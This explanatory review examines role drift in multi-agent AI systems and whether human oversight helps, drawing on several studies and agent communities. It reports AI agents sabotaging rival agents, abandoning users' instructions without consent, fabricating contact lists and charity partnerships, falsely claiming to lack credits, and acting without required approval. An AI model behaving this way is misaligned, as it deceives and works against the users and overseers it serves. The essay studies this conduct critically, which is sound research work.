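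The prompts "did not make much difference". All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces and speeds that didn't suit human players. The choice of model affected coordination much more. With 80 agents, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview got most of their changes accepted, largely because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high acceptance rate with substantial work on shared files.

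This does not necessarily contradict the ATC results, because Anthropic only described the roles in prompts, while ATC enforced them. Anthropic also does not report whether the agents kept their roles, so the roles may have been useless or the agents may have ignored them. If every game is bad, it is also hard to tell whether one form of organisation works better than another. Anthropic concludes that models currently need "significant human direction" for this kind of work. That is plausible, but no swarm had a human director, so the experiment could not show how much one would have helped.

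Agents can also divide up work without assigned roles. In another experiment, 45 agents received the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 open-source projects, and some began to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. The Mythos Preview swarm found 266 flaws, compared with 21 for agents working separately, but it also used about four times as many tokens and searched more of the code. In a team like this, taking on a new job is flexibility rather than drift.

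Dividing work can also worsen a team's results even when every agent keeps its role. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision to make, such as whom to hire, and split the relevant facts among them. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the best option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on the other models. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose the best option.

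### Agents that keep their assignments too faithfully

In the same report, Anthropic describes a conflict between three copies of a model, each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew about the others. Every model tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose and began to sabotage them, for example by disabling their accounts or running scripts that shut down their programs.

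These agents were still working on their assigned tasks, so a check limited to that would have missed the sabotage. A contract that prohibited interfering with other agents could have allowed it to be detected.

Newer models often settled the conflict. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. In many of the successful runs, the agents apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to intervene. This was probably the right response, since they could not tell from their instructions which language the program's owner wanted.

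In several Mythos 5 runs, however, the agents held a contest to see whose version ran fastest, and the losers gave way. This ended the fighting, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions without asking the users. That could count as goal drift, even though these agents behaved better than the ones that kept fighting.

### Simulated figures for human intervention

*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports that, in 847 simulated workflows with synthetic labels, drifting systems needed human intervention 0.98 times per task, compared with 0.31 times for stable ones, and had a success rate of 50.6%, compared with 87.3%. No person intervened in any of these workflows, so the figures are of limited use as evidence about real teams.

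The paper's methods section makes clear that the workflows were simulations, but its limitations section obscures this by referring to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and to observation periods of up to 18 months.

The rise in interventions is also partly built into the comparison, because Rath classifies systems as drifting or stable using an index of 12 measures that includes the rate of human intervention. A system with more interventions is therefore more likely to count as drifting.

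The index's measure of role adherence has a different problem. It is based on how closely each agent is associated with particular types of task, not on whether its instructions assign it those tasks, so two agents that had swapped jobs could still get a perfect score. Rath's list of measures may be useful to someone monitoring a real system, but his results are not evidence about how often people have to step in.

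### What a human manager would still have to supply

Automatic checks can take over some of a manager's routine work. ATC reads every message and sends it back for rewriting, RoleFix reassigns tasks, and signed permissions stop an agent from acting beyond its authority. A person could in principle do all of this, but twelve agents can produce messages faster than anyone could read them.

Choosing when to intervene is harder to automate. Shen and colleagues trained a supervising model that estimates whether an intervention could change the outcome and chooses one only if the estimate is high enough. To train it, they returned to intermediate points in earlier runs, tried several interventions at each, and compared the results with runs that continued without intervention. The trained supervisor improved a five-role team's performance by 5.34 points, while an untrained version lowered it. Badly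 timed interruptions, whether from a model or a person, could plausibly do more harm than good.

That training depended on tasks whose results the researchers could score. Nobody has an equally clear score for whether a game is enjoyable, which may be one reason the swarms' games were so poor. A person can play the game and tell the agents what is wrong with it.

Someone also has to decide what the roles should be. ATC needs new descriptions, examples and rules for each field of work, and it will enforce a badly written contract as strictly as a good one. Maliha and colleagues warn that this could suppress useful disagreement, and they recommend human oversight and fact-checking alongside ATC in high-stakes work.

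Well-designed roles do not guarantee a good result. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system, because accidents can happen even when every component works as designed. Information about such failures has to reach someone who can act on it. Whether people notice the failures in time is a separate question. None of these studies compared an automatic check with a human manager doing the same job.

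A manager can supply information from outside the system. ATC can make the executor wait until the verifier has confirmed an approval, but it cannot determine whether the finance lead really approved the contract if nobody has recorded her answer. A manager could phone her and ask.

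## Projects run with more and with less human participation

Some researchers have run the same kind of project with agents alone and then with a person involved. The work usually improved when a person took part. But four of the main studies focused on the quality of the results and did not report a separate score for role adherence, so they can't show whether the person improved the work by keeping the agents in their roles.

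### Supplying information and correcting a role

Marta's remark about her knee gave her agent information it lacked, while her reminder that it was booking for her returned it to its role. Either might lead to a better room. A document given to the agents at the start could do as much as a person if they only lacked information, but it would probably change little if they were leaving their roles. In that case, a reminder or an enforced permission would be more useful.

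Much of the feedback that people give in these experiments corrects the agents' work rather than their role. For example, when a teacher tells agents that a quiz is too hard, the agent that wrote it may have been in its role the whole time. To show that a comment restored a role, researchers would have to label the agents' messages as in or out of role before and after the comment.

### Checkpoints in a research team

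*Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes an early experiment of this kind, in which a team of agents turns a person's research idea into code and a written report. A PhD student agent reviews the literature and plans the experiments with a postdoc agent. Two engineer agents prepare the data, and one of them runs the experiments. The PhD agent then writes the report with a professor agent, reads reviews from three other agents, and decides whether to revise it.

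In autonomous mode, the person supplies only the idea. In co-pilot mode, she also checks the work at the end of each subtask, and either lets the team continue or has it repeat the subtask with her notes. For example, she might ask the team to add a missing paper to the literature review or a missing technique to the experiments. In both cases she is supplying information or correcting the work, not telling an agent that it has left its role.

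Outside reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 3.8 out of 10 and the co-pilot papers 4.38. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, averaged about 5.9. The co-pilot sample seems too small to establish a gain of about half a point. Each co-pilot produced two papers, one on a set topic and one on a topic of their own, and the averages for each type are all multiples of 0.25, which would fit four co-pilots and eight papers.

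The co-pilots themselves rated the quality of the experiments at only 2.38 out of 5, whereas other people had given 3.2 to autonomous papers from the same model. Schmidgall and colleagues attribute the lower score to the difficulty of getting the agents to carry out a researcher's exact plan. But someone who had a plan may also judge the result more harshly than a stranger would.

The models in this experiment are long out of date, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. Model reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 6.1, far above the human reviewers' 3.8. This gap is still a useful warning for later studies that a model judge may be a poor guide to the quality of open-ended work.

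### Four ways to involve a teacher

*Instructional Agents* (Yao, Xu and colleagues, later in 2025) applied the same checkpoint design to university courses and added two intermediate modes, which come closer to separating information from correction. The agents play a lecturer, an instructional designer, a teaching assistant, a course coordinator and a programme chair. They jointly write the learning objectives, syllabus, slides, lecture scripts and assessments.

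Five experienced instructors per course rated the materials by how much revision they needed, from 1 (start again) to 5 (almost ready to use). The ratings below are averages over five courses.

| Mode | What the human teacher contributes | Teacher's time | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | The course name or topic | None | 3.01 |
| Catalog-guided | A description of the students, policies and preferences, before the run | 10–15 minutes | 3.52 |
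| Feedback-guided | Suggestions on finished parts, which the agents then redo | 20–30 minutes | 3.45 |
| Full co-pilot | The catalog, plus feedback after every subtask | 30–45 minutes | 3.74 |

The catalog raised the rating by about half a point, although nobody intervened once the agents had started. This is good evidence that information alone can provide much of the benefit of human participation.

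Feedback alone raised the rating by 0.45 points. If feedback and the catalog helped in completely separate ways, together they should have added about 0.96 points, but co-pilot mode, which combined them, added only 0.73. Some of the feedback may therefore have repeated information in the catalog, such as that the students know little mathematics. This calculation is rough because effects on a rating scale don't necessarily add up and the co-pilots gave feedback more often.

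The catalog was more useful than feedback for learning objectives (4.01 compared with 3.78) and syllabuses, while feedback was more useful for slides (3.32 compared with 3.20) and lecture scripts. This makes sense, because a teacher knows the grading policy before the course exists but can only notice that a slide is confusing after seeing it.

Some of the improvement may have come from the agents redoing their work rather than from the teacher. The modes with human input used 32% to 66% more tokens than autonomous mode, partly because the agents did some of the work again. In the debates that Becker and colleagues studied, a second attempt with no new information helped at least as much as advice. To rule out this explanation, Yao and colleagues would have needed a run in which the agents redid their work without comments.

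The study also tested the value of the roles by removing agents from the autonomous team. The average rating fell from 3.01 to between 2.75 and 2.91 when one agent was missing, and to 2.33 when a single agent did everything. Several roles seem to help, but the test doesn't show whether the agents stayed in them. If the teaching assistant agent had started to redesign the syllabus, the study would have recorded only the effect on the ratings.

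### Five levels of participation

The largest of these comparisons, published in July 2026, comes from Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-BENCH*. The benchmark contains 397 tasks in customer service, coding, research and bargaining. It uses a scale of human participation with five levels:

- A1, full automation: the agents work without any human involvement.
- A2, minimal input: the agents ask a person for input only at key points.
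- A3, equal partnership: the person and the agents work back and forth.
- A4, agent-assisted: the person leads and the agents assist.
- A5, human-driven: the work depends on continuous human involvement.

The experiments covered A1, A3 and A4. GPT-4.1 simulated the humans by default, with private information and a personality to play. Real people took part only to check the quality of 79 scenarios. All the results therefore show what happens when another model joins the agents, and simulated users tend to be more cooperative than real ones.

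The levels are also narrower in practice than their names suggest. At A1, the agents have no way to contact a person and don't know that there is one. At A3, they can ask for information, comments or approval, but the simulated person speaks only when asked. In the comparison of all three levels, A4 fell short of having a person lead the project. It added a single message of prepared information at a fixed turn, told the agents to give such messages high priority, and lowered their threshold for seeking approval.

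Wu and colleagues compared the three levels on coding and research tasks, using agents that ran on GPT-4.1. The table shows how many tasks the agents completed on their first attempt.

| Level | Coding (115 tasks) | Research (30 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 39.1% (45 tasks) | 13.3% (4 tasks) |
| A3 | 52.2% (60 tasks) | 66.7% (20 tasks) |
| A4 | 63.5% (73 tasks) | 70.0% (21 tasks) |

The improvement on research tasks from A1 to A3 is too large to attribute to chance, but it depended on the model. GPT-4.1-mini rose from 6.7% to 40.0%, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 20.0% and Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.1 8B stayed at zero. GPT-4.1 judged the results, and the experience with Agent Laboratory suggests caution about a model's assessment of research. Across all five models and all task types, A3 raised the success rate by an average of 8.4 percentage points.

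The failures show that making a person available is not enough, because the model must also consult them and be able to use their help. In research, Claude Sonnet 4 usually delivered a proposal but rarely consulted the simulated person, who contributed only 10.9% of the steps. In coding, the simulated person contributed 41.4% of the steps when working with Llama, but the model was too weak to use the help.

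The user's personality also affected the results. The researchers tried three personalities for each type of task. In coding, these were a novice, a senior reviewer and a very impatient developer. The success rate differed by 21.8 points between the best and worst of these, more than the 13 points gained by moving from A1 to A3. In a smaller test on 60 tasks, the researchers had other models play the user. GPT-4.1 agents always did better at A3 than at A1, but their success rate at A3 ranged from 26.7% to 40.0%, depending on which model played the user.

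HAS-BENCH is designed to make a person useful, adapting existing tasks so that the simulated person holds facts, preferences or authority that the agents lack. In more than half of the tasks, the main difficulty is a fact known only to the person or a requirement that nobody has stated. For these tasks, the step from A1 to A3 mostly tests what happens when agents can obtain missing information, and provides little evidence about whether they would otherwise have left their roles.

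### How participation can break a task

More human participation did not help with every task. At A4, the agents completed 19 coding tasks that they had failed at A3, but failed 6 that they had completed. In research, they gained 8 tasks and lost 7. Both levels included a person, so these figures do not measure the effect of adding one to an autonomous team. For the step from A1 to A3, the published rates imply 24 coding tasks gained and 9 lost, and 17 research tasks gained and 1 lost.

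A model judge examined the 13 tasks lost at A4. It attributed 6 of the 7 research failures to an intervention that came too early, and 5 of the 6 coding failures to redundant or distracting input. It found no case in which the person's message was misleading, so accurate information can apparently cause a task to fail.

If a person mentions a dataset before the agents have chosen a research question, the agents might design the whole study around it. If she describes a requirement that a program already meets, an agent might rewrite working code and introduce a bug. The instruction to treat her message as a high priority would make both mistakes more likely.

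However, the judge attributed all 13 failures to the intervention and none to an unrelated mistake. This is questionable, because the agents attempted each task only once at each level, and some results would probably have changed on a second attempt, even under the same conditions. The gain of eight research tasks and the loss of seven could easily be due to chance. A badly timed message might also draw an agent out of its role, for example by leading a reviewer to start writing code, but the judge had no category for that.

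### Answers, comments and approvals

In another experiment, Wu and colleagues separated three kinds of help the simulated person could give: clarification (supplying missing information), feedback (commenting on a plan or draft) and control (approving, blocking or taking over an action). The table covers the tasks that GPT-4.1 agents had failed at A1 and shows the percentage they completed with each kind of help.

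| Main difficulty of the task | Clarification only | Feedback only | Control only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts known only to the person | 48 | 44 | 33 | 44 |
| Unstated requirements | 29 | 17 | 21 | 21 |
| Wishes of several people | 18 | 35 | 15 | 24 |
| Work that needs repeated checking | 14 | 31 | 17 | 24 |
| A goal that changes during the run | 22 | 33 | 11 | 44 |

Clarification helped most when the agents lacked facts or requirements, and feedback helped most when a draft needed checking or had to satisfy several people. This supports the idea that supplying information and making corrections are different kinds of help, although the corrections here were to the agents' work, not their roles. In four of the five rows, combining all three kinds of help did worse than using the best one alone.

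The differences are less certain than they look. The percentages for changing goals would fit a group of only nine tasks, in which each task would count for 11 points. Control alone also recovered 33% of the tasks with hidden facts, which is odd because an approval should not supply facts. The simulated person may have revealed information while approving things, or some of these tasks might have succeeded on a second attempt without help.

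The closest thing to a measure of role adherence comes from tasks with protected actions, which an agent may take only after a person approves them. Agents stayed within this limit on their authority in 51% of tasks with clarification alone, 54% with feedback alone and 100% with control alone.

But agents without the control option had no formal way to obtain approval, so any protected action they took counted as a violation, and part of the difference follows from that definition. The measure also checks only that approval came first, not whether the person judged well, so approving every request would have produced the same perfect score. The result is better evidence that the approval step worked than that a human had a stabilising influence. A model judge also checked for actions beyond an agent's authorised role, but it combined them with five other kinds of unsafe action in a single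 score.

### An adviser, a coach or a delegate

Real people can make the outcome worse when they participate more. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three. Each player had chips of several colours, which were worth different amounts to different players. On each turn, one player proposed a trade and the other two privately accepted or declined it. If both accepted, chance decided which of them made the trade. After nine turns, each player kept any value gained since the start, called the surplus.

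The players had help from an assistant based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. It came in three forms:

- The adviser recommended a move, and the player decided what to do with it.
- The coach commented on a move that the player had drafted.
- The delegate made the move itself.

Everyone played three games, one with each form of assistant, in varying order. All three forms used the same model, so the comparison isolates the effect of how players and the assistant shared decisions. On any turn, players could ignore the assistant and act alone.

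The players preferred the adviser (44%) to the delegate (19%), but only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total surplus. The benefit to the individuals who delegated is less certain. Many players with access to the delegate did not use it, which dilutes the average gain among those with access. After adjusting for this, Zhu and colleagues estimate a gain about 1.5 times as large, but still call it "suggestive". Players who were not using the assistant gained 21.6% when others delegated, apparently because the delegates offered them better trades.

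The researchers explain the delegate's advantage by what they call a human filter. In all three forms, the assistant's proposals created more value for the two trading partners than the proposals people made on their own. But people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored its suggestions and went back to people's usual cautious trades. Nobody filtered the delegate's proposals, so it did better without being a more capable model.

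This is consistent with the benefits of participation in the other experiments. A player in this game has little to tell the assistant, because the chip values fully define a good result. Marta's agent, by contrast, depended on her for facts it could not otherwise have known. If her hotel booking had been scored only on price, her refusal of the non-refundable room would have looked like an example of the human filter.

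The game also provides little evidence about roles. The researchers studied surplus, people's use of the assistant and the quality of its proposals, but not whether it stayed loyal to its player. Surplus is an ambiguous sign of loyalty because the other players gain both when a delegate finds trades good for both sides and when it gives away too much. Zhu and colleagues favour the first interpretation and describe the delegates as cooperative market-makers. The suggestive gains for the people who delegated fit that view, but the average gain could be positive even if some delegates served the wrong player.

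## Open-ended agent communities, with people and without

Most of the experiments described so far ended after a single task or a few rounds. Other groups of agents run for days or months, often with open-ended goals. In some of these communities people talk to the agents or secretly direct them, and in others nobody intervenes. No published study appears to have run the same community with and without people, so any difference between the two kinds could be due to something other than human involvement.

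### Visitors in the AI Village

The AI Village is a group of agents that has worked together every weekday since April 2025. Each agent has its own computer with internet access, and they share a group chat. AI Digest, the research group that organises the project, gives them a new goal every one to four weeks, such as raising money for charity or organising an event. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that 19 models pursued 16 goals in the first nine months.

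The organisers usually assign a goal rather than separate roles, so an agent that strays from it is mostly an example of goal drift. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 neglected their goals for weeks to work on spreadsheets. While the agents were planning an event, o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. The other agents believed the list was real, and each lost more than eight hours as a result.

At first, anyone watching could write in the group chat, and some visitors helped. During the first fundraiser, Claude 3.7 Sonnet drafted a thank-you email to donors and made up an address to send it to. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, a human had to ground the model by pointing out that the address did not exist, so debugging could not get the email through.

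Other visitors led the agents away from their goal. They persuaded Claude 3.7 Sonnet to make arcade games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet to watch cat videos and Gemini 2.5 Pro to teach mathematics in Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was also briefly sidetracked looking for a link between effective altruism (a charity movement) and EA Sports (a video game maker). Chat models learn to help whoever is talking to them, so each new visitor was a potential distraction.

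An audience also did not guarantee that someone would catch a mistake quickly. Chat was open while the agents worked on the event goal, yet they still lost days of work because of the invented contact list.

### Why the two periods are hard to compare

The organisers later closed the chat to the public. According to Tekofsky's review, this happened midway through a merchandise-selling contest that began in the spring or early summer of 2025. Binksmith says in *How the AI Village works* that visitors could write until August.

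With visitors in the chat, the agents raised about $2,000 for charity and brought 23 people to an event in a San Francisco park. After the chat closed, they recruited 39 people for an experiment they had designed, but mistakenly left out a control group. One agent also gained 98 subscribers to its newsletter. These results are hard to compare because the goals were very different.

The agents also changed. By the end of 2025, GPT-5.2 had not repeated o3's habit of abandoning goals for spreadsheets, and Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks that had led Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a "plea for help". The group had grown from four agents to ten and worked four or five hours a day instead of two.

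Binksmith explains that the early agents needed "hand-holding", and that the organisers closed the chat once more capable models could work independently. The models' ability therefore helped determine whether people were present. If agents stayed closer to their goals after the visitors left, the cause may have been the models' greater ability rather than the visitors' absence.

A fairer test would give two copies of the Village the same models and goal, and open only one to visitors. The organisers have already made a similar comparison to answer another question. In a computer game contest, agents told each other which games they were winning, and others copied their choices. When the organisers repeated the contest without this sharing, each agent stuck with the first game it had tried.

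The agents still needed human oversight after the chat was closed. Claude agents later tried to send about 300 emails promoting their projects, most of which contained invented claims about partnerships with charities or the success of a game. Only a few dozen reached anyone, because the rest went to addresses that did not exist. Agents now need the organisers' approval before they contact anyone who has not written to them first.

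### The Village in 2026

Binksmith reports that by 2026 the organisers typically sent only one to four steering messages in a 20-hour week, besides the message that set the goal. Each agent's system prompt also contained a reminder of the goal. Agents still sometimes strayed so far from the goal that the organisers stepped in. In other cases the organisers let them continue, to see what would happen. The organisers do not say how often either occurred.

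To test whether their harness was holding the agents back, the organisers also ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a harness based on Claude Code. They noticed no major difference in competence over four months. The comparison was informal and covered only one model, but it is some evidence that the Village's failures do not all come from its harness.

Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, observed the Village from outside after it had grown to 27 agents. She reports that agents usually accept corrections from people, but may reject one that contradicts the group's records. In one case, the agents spent a day looking for a document they had imagined. When people told them it did not exist, the agents took this as an attempt to deceive them. They treated their logs of discussing and searching for the document as evidence that it was real.

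One of the Village's projects did assign roles. The agents were building a computer game, and each day they secretly rolled a virtual die. Any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur, who had to slip a reference to an egg into the code without getting caught. Some saboteurs gave themselves away in the chat, and others were very reluctant to do any harm. Kozobarich attributes this reluctance to their helpfulness, which would fit the idea that trained habits pull models back towards the assistant role. The saboteurs that gave themselves away may simply have been bad at keeping secrets.

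In the same game, the others voted out an agent that had stopped working because of a technical fault. An organiser confirmed the fault the next day, but the agents let their vote stand. One of them noted in its memory that the removed agent had been "falsely claiming platform issues". A person's correction may therefore have little lasting effect if the agents record a different version of events in the notes they will read later.

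### Human direction on Moltbook

In the Village, anyone can see when a person has told an agent what to do. This was much harder to see on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Only agents were allowed to post, but people could watch. Within days, agents were apparently discussing their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and calling for the end of humanity.

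Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out how much of the agents' behavior on Moltbook came from people. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. A person can also prompt an agent to post at any time, so Li treated irregular timing as a sign of human influence.

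The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by the average gap. Suppose one agent leaves gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours, and another leaves gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13. Both average four hours, but the first scores about 0.2 and the second about 1.3. Li classed scores below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

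The method classified 15.3% of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and 29.9% as unclear. It could not classify the 82% of agents that had posted fewer than five times.

These percentages are less certain than they look, because an agent can post irregularly without human involvement. An agent that posted at a random half of its four-hourly checks would score about 0.7 and count as unclear. A site shutdown could raise the score even more. Li describes a 44-hour outage after a security breach, although the dates in the paper make it about 68 hours. If the calculation includes this gap, an agent with 20 gaps of four hours and one of 68 hours would score about 1.9, well inside the human-influenced group.

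Li had no list of posts known to come from people, so the outage was also the main check on the method. When the site returned, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, and Li concludes that human-operated agents came back first. But elsewhere Li contradicts this by saying that autonomous agents resumed before human operators did, to explain why regular posting was common in the first few days.

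### How far human influence spread

Li traced six topics that had attracted wide attention and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Three of the first posters had irregular timing, one fell in the unclear group, and Li could not classify the other two by timing. This is weak evidence on its own, because only about 15% of classifiable agents counted as autonomous, so four agents picked at random would include none of them about half the time.

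Other evidence for human direction is stronger. The security breach showed that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and that people could post as any agent. Four accounts wrote about a third of the comments Li first collected, nearly all on one day, and often replied to the same post within seconds of each other. Moltbook's instructions suggested topics such as how an agent had helped "your human". *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) also cites a study that found that activity peaked during American and European business hours.

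An agent's behavior could therefore look autonomous even though someone had typed a prompt, run a script or written the agent's instructions in advance. An agent that Li's method classes as autonomous may still be following a personality its owner wrote. Its regular timing only suggests that nobody prompted its posts one by one.

Human influence seems to have spread mainly through new posts. On average, 91% of the material on the six topics appeared in posts and 9% in replies. Threads started by human-influenced agents averaged 24 comments, compared with 15 for threads started by autonomous agents.

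Li also estimated how quickly the influence faded, using 267 threads that contained replies to replies. The paper gives a half-life of 0.58 reply levels for human-influenced threads and 0.72 for autonomous ones. This would mean that human influence halves before the first reply, but the calculation used the average number of words at each level:

| Who started the thread | Original post | First reply | Reply to the reply |
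|---|---|---|---|
| Human-influenced agent | 119 words | 65 words | 16 words |
| Autonomous agent | 67 words | 68 words | 38 words |

Replies became shorter, but this does not show that agents stopped discussing what a person had introduced, since a one-line reply can agree completely with a long post. The half-life for autonomous threads also fits them poorly. Simple halving at that rate would cut 67 words to about 25 after one reply, but the actual average was 68. How long human influence lasted on Moltbook is still unknown.

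### Did Moltbook's agents keep their personas?

Many agents on Moltbook had a public description of their character or interests, which was the closest thing they had to a role. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) used an embedding model to compare these descriptions with what the agents wrote. As a baseline, they also paired descriptions at random with other agents' writing, and set a similarity threshold that only 5% of these pairs exceeded.

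Only 5.8% of the agents' posts and 11.0% of their comments exceeded the similarity threshold, so the posts matched the descriptions of the agents that wrote them barely more often than chance. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 by the seventh.

Some of this may reflect orders from owners. More than half of the posts in the dataset were commands for trading a digital token. If an owner told an agent that described itself as a philosopher to trade tokens, the agent would seem to have drifted even though it was doing as told.

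*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports that the content of agents' posts changed only modestly, and that the busiest agents were the most stable. This is compatible with the first result, because an agent can ignore its description consistently from the start.

*Form Without Function* (2026) likewise found that the agents' stated identities rarely predicted their behaviour. Agents changed their behaviour overnight when the platform imposed hard limits, but they largely ignored softer guidance. People may therefore influence such a community more by changing its rules than by describing characters or offering advice.

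### Emergence AI's simulated towns

Emergence AI, a company that builds agent software, ran five simulated towns for 15 days each. Each town had ten agents with roles such as scientist, engineer and conflict mediator. The agents governed themselves by voting and had to earn energy to survive. The rules prohibited theft, violence and arson, but the agents had tools to commit all three.

Four towns each used a single model, and the fifth used a mixture of all four models. The table shows the results from Emergence AI's report, *Emergence World*, which counts punches, thefts and arson as crimes.

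| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 |
| Mixture | 3 | 352 |

The agents' roles seem to have had much less effect on crime than the model did. Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026), in a paper also called *Emergence World*, report that 3.6% of the risk researcher's actions broke the rules in the all-Grok town, and none did in the all-Claude town. But whether an agent follows the rules doesn't show how well it does its job. The published measures cover things such as votes, friendships and crimes, but not whether agents did the work their roles called for, such as mediating disputes.

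The Claude town had a low crime rate, but its agents were not always honest. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases there of agents falsely claiming to have run out of credits, more than in any other town.

News stories based on the company's report call for some caution. According to the report, Claude agents were peaceful among themselves but took up "intimidation and theft" in the mixed town. In the paper, one of the two Claude agents there committed three violations and the other none, out of 8,168 actions between them. This is weak evidence that they learned crime from their neighbours. The paper also attributes only 237 violations to the mixed town's agents, while the report counts 352 crimes there.

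Grok's results suggest that the other agents in a town had a larger effect on behavior. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4% in the mixed town. However, the all-Grok town died out after about four days, and the published figures come from one run of each town. Akkil and colleagues say that repeated runs had similar overall outcomes but different numbers, and they present the patterns as illustrations, not causal findings.

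The experiment varied only the models, so it cannot show whether a human mayor or supervisor would have kept any town in order. Akkil and colleagues note that the towns had begun to diverge within the first week. That might give a person time to step in, although in the Grok town they would have had less than four days.

### Groups with a rising share of agents

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, varied the proportion of people and agents in groups of 24. Every member received the same abstract picture, made from geometric pieces. In each of 40 rounds, the software paired members at random. Both partners described the picture in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores, so they had a reason to settle on a common description. They knew a partner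 might be an AI, but not how many agents were in the group.

The table shows how similar the members' descriptions were in the final round, on a scale where 1 means essentially identical.

| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | 0.751 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | 0.594 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

Chen and colleagues identify three regimes, depending on the share of agents in the group. With a few agents, the group agreed slightly more than people did alone, and the agents seemed to adapt to the people. When agents made up a third or half of the group, agreement fell because neither side fully adapted to the other. When they made up three quarters, the group agreed again, but on what the agents favored.

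The descriptions changed too. The group with three agents settled on sentences describing things such as a sitting rabbit, while the group with 18 agents wrote about triangles, squares and asymmetry. The people in that group were less satisfied with the final description, even though they had come to share it.

The agents had two advantages: they all ran on the same model, so their first descriptions were alike, and they changed their wording less than people. People were generally less willing to copy a partner they believed to be an AI, but more willing to copy a description close to what the rest of the group was writing. As the number of agents grew, a larger share of the group wrote like an agent.

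In further groups that were one-third agents, Chen and colleagues told the agents either to copy their partners or to keep their own wording. Agents told to copy had less influence on the ideas in the final description. Those told to keep their wording had more influence, but their groups agreed less overall.

Judging by the numbers of participants, the researchers ran only one group for each proportion of agents. Members of a group influence each other, so a single early description could have shaped the whole result. The statistical tests compare individuals within these groups, so they can't rule this out. The three regimes are therefore a promising pattern that needs to be replicated, preferably with agents from several model families.

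Nobody in the game had an assigned role, so it did not measure role drift. It does suggest that adding a person to a group of agents may not stabilize the group. Six people among 18 agents moved towards the agents' way of describing the picture, and a lone human supervisor might come under similar pressure. But a supervisor has authority that these players lacked. The game also rewarded everyone for agreeing, so copying a partner helped players succeed, whereas echoing is a failure in a negotiation.

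## Crisis decisions by experts, mixed teams and models

Researchers have begun to give language models roles that people hold in a crisis, such as reactor operator, presidential adviser or head of state. In these experiments, an agent can stay fully in its role and still make a terrible decision, sometimes because the role requires it.

Suppose an agent plays a defence minister in an exercise, and its instructions describe a proud man who distrusts the other side. The agent might stop acting as the minister and start advising both governments on how to make peace, which would be role drift. It might instead stay in role but make choices that such ministers rarely make, so people would learn little about real ministers from the exercise. Or it might take the description so literally that it orders a strike that the real man would have been too frightened to order.

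A measure of role adherence would detect only the peacemaker. To recognize that a minister's choices are unrealistic, researchers need to know what real people choose in the same situation. Reminding the over-literal minister of his role could make him more aggressive.

### Simulating two reactor crews

Engineers use human reliability analysis to estimate how likely plant operators are to make mistakes. Xiao, Tong and colleagues (2026) argue in *TEAM-SimHRA* that the usual methods, which assign a single operator an error probability for each task, miss the ways a whole crew can fail. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the crew held on to a wrong diagnosis for about 138 minutes. At Chernobyl in 1986, a deputy chief engineer's authority kept his subordinates from objecting to a dangerous test.

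TEAM-SimHRA re-enacts the Three Mile Island and Chernobyl accidents with three agents of different ranks, all running on DeepSeek-V3.2. Each agent's prompt describes the knowledge, responsibilities and rank of the person it plays, and how he behaves under stress, including how readily he defers to a superior. At the start of each round, the program gives the agents a description of what was happening in the plant at that point in the real accident. A round represents about ten minutes at Three Mile Island and about two at Chernobyl.

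The agents are supposed to make the same mistakes as the crews. In pilot runs they often did better, in three ways:

- Premature escalation, in which agents found the right diagnosis or began the recovery much earlier than the real crew.
- Rational override, in which agents dropped the crew's mistaken interpretation for a more sensible one.
- Authority inversion, in which junior agents firmly challenged superiors whom the real operators had obeyed.

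All three count as drift here because the purpose is to study how crews fail. In a real control room, they would usually be welcome. A reactor operator at Chernobyl who had refused to continue the test would have overstepped his rank, but he might have prevented the explosion.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the drift to current models' general tendency to leave their roles as a dialogue grows. It could also come from DeepSeek-V3.2's training data, which presumably included accounts of both accidents. That would make it hard for the model to play someone who doesn't know what is wrong with the reactor. Running the same test on an invented accident would help separate these explanations.

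### A moderator that keeps the mistakes in

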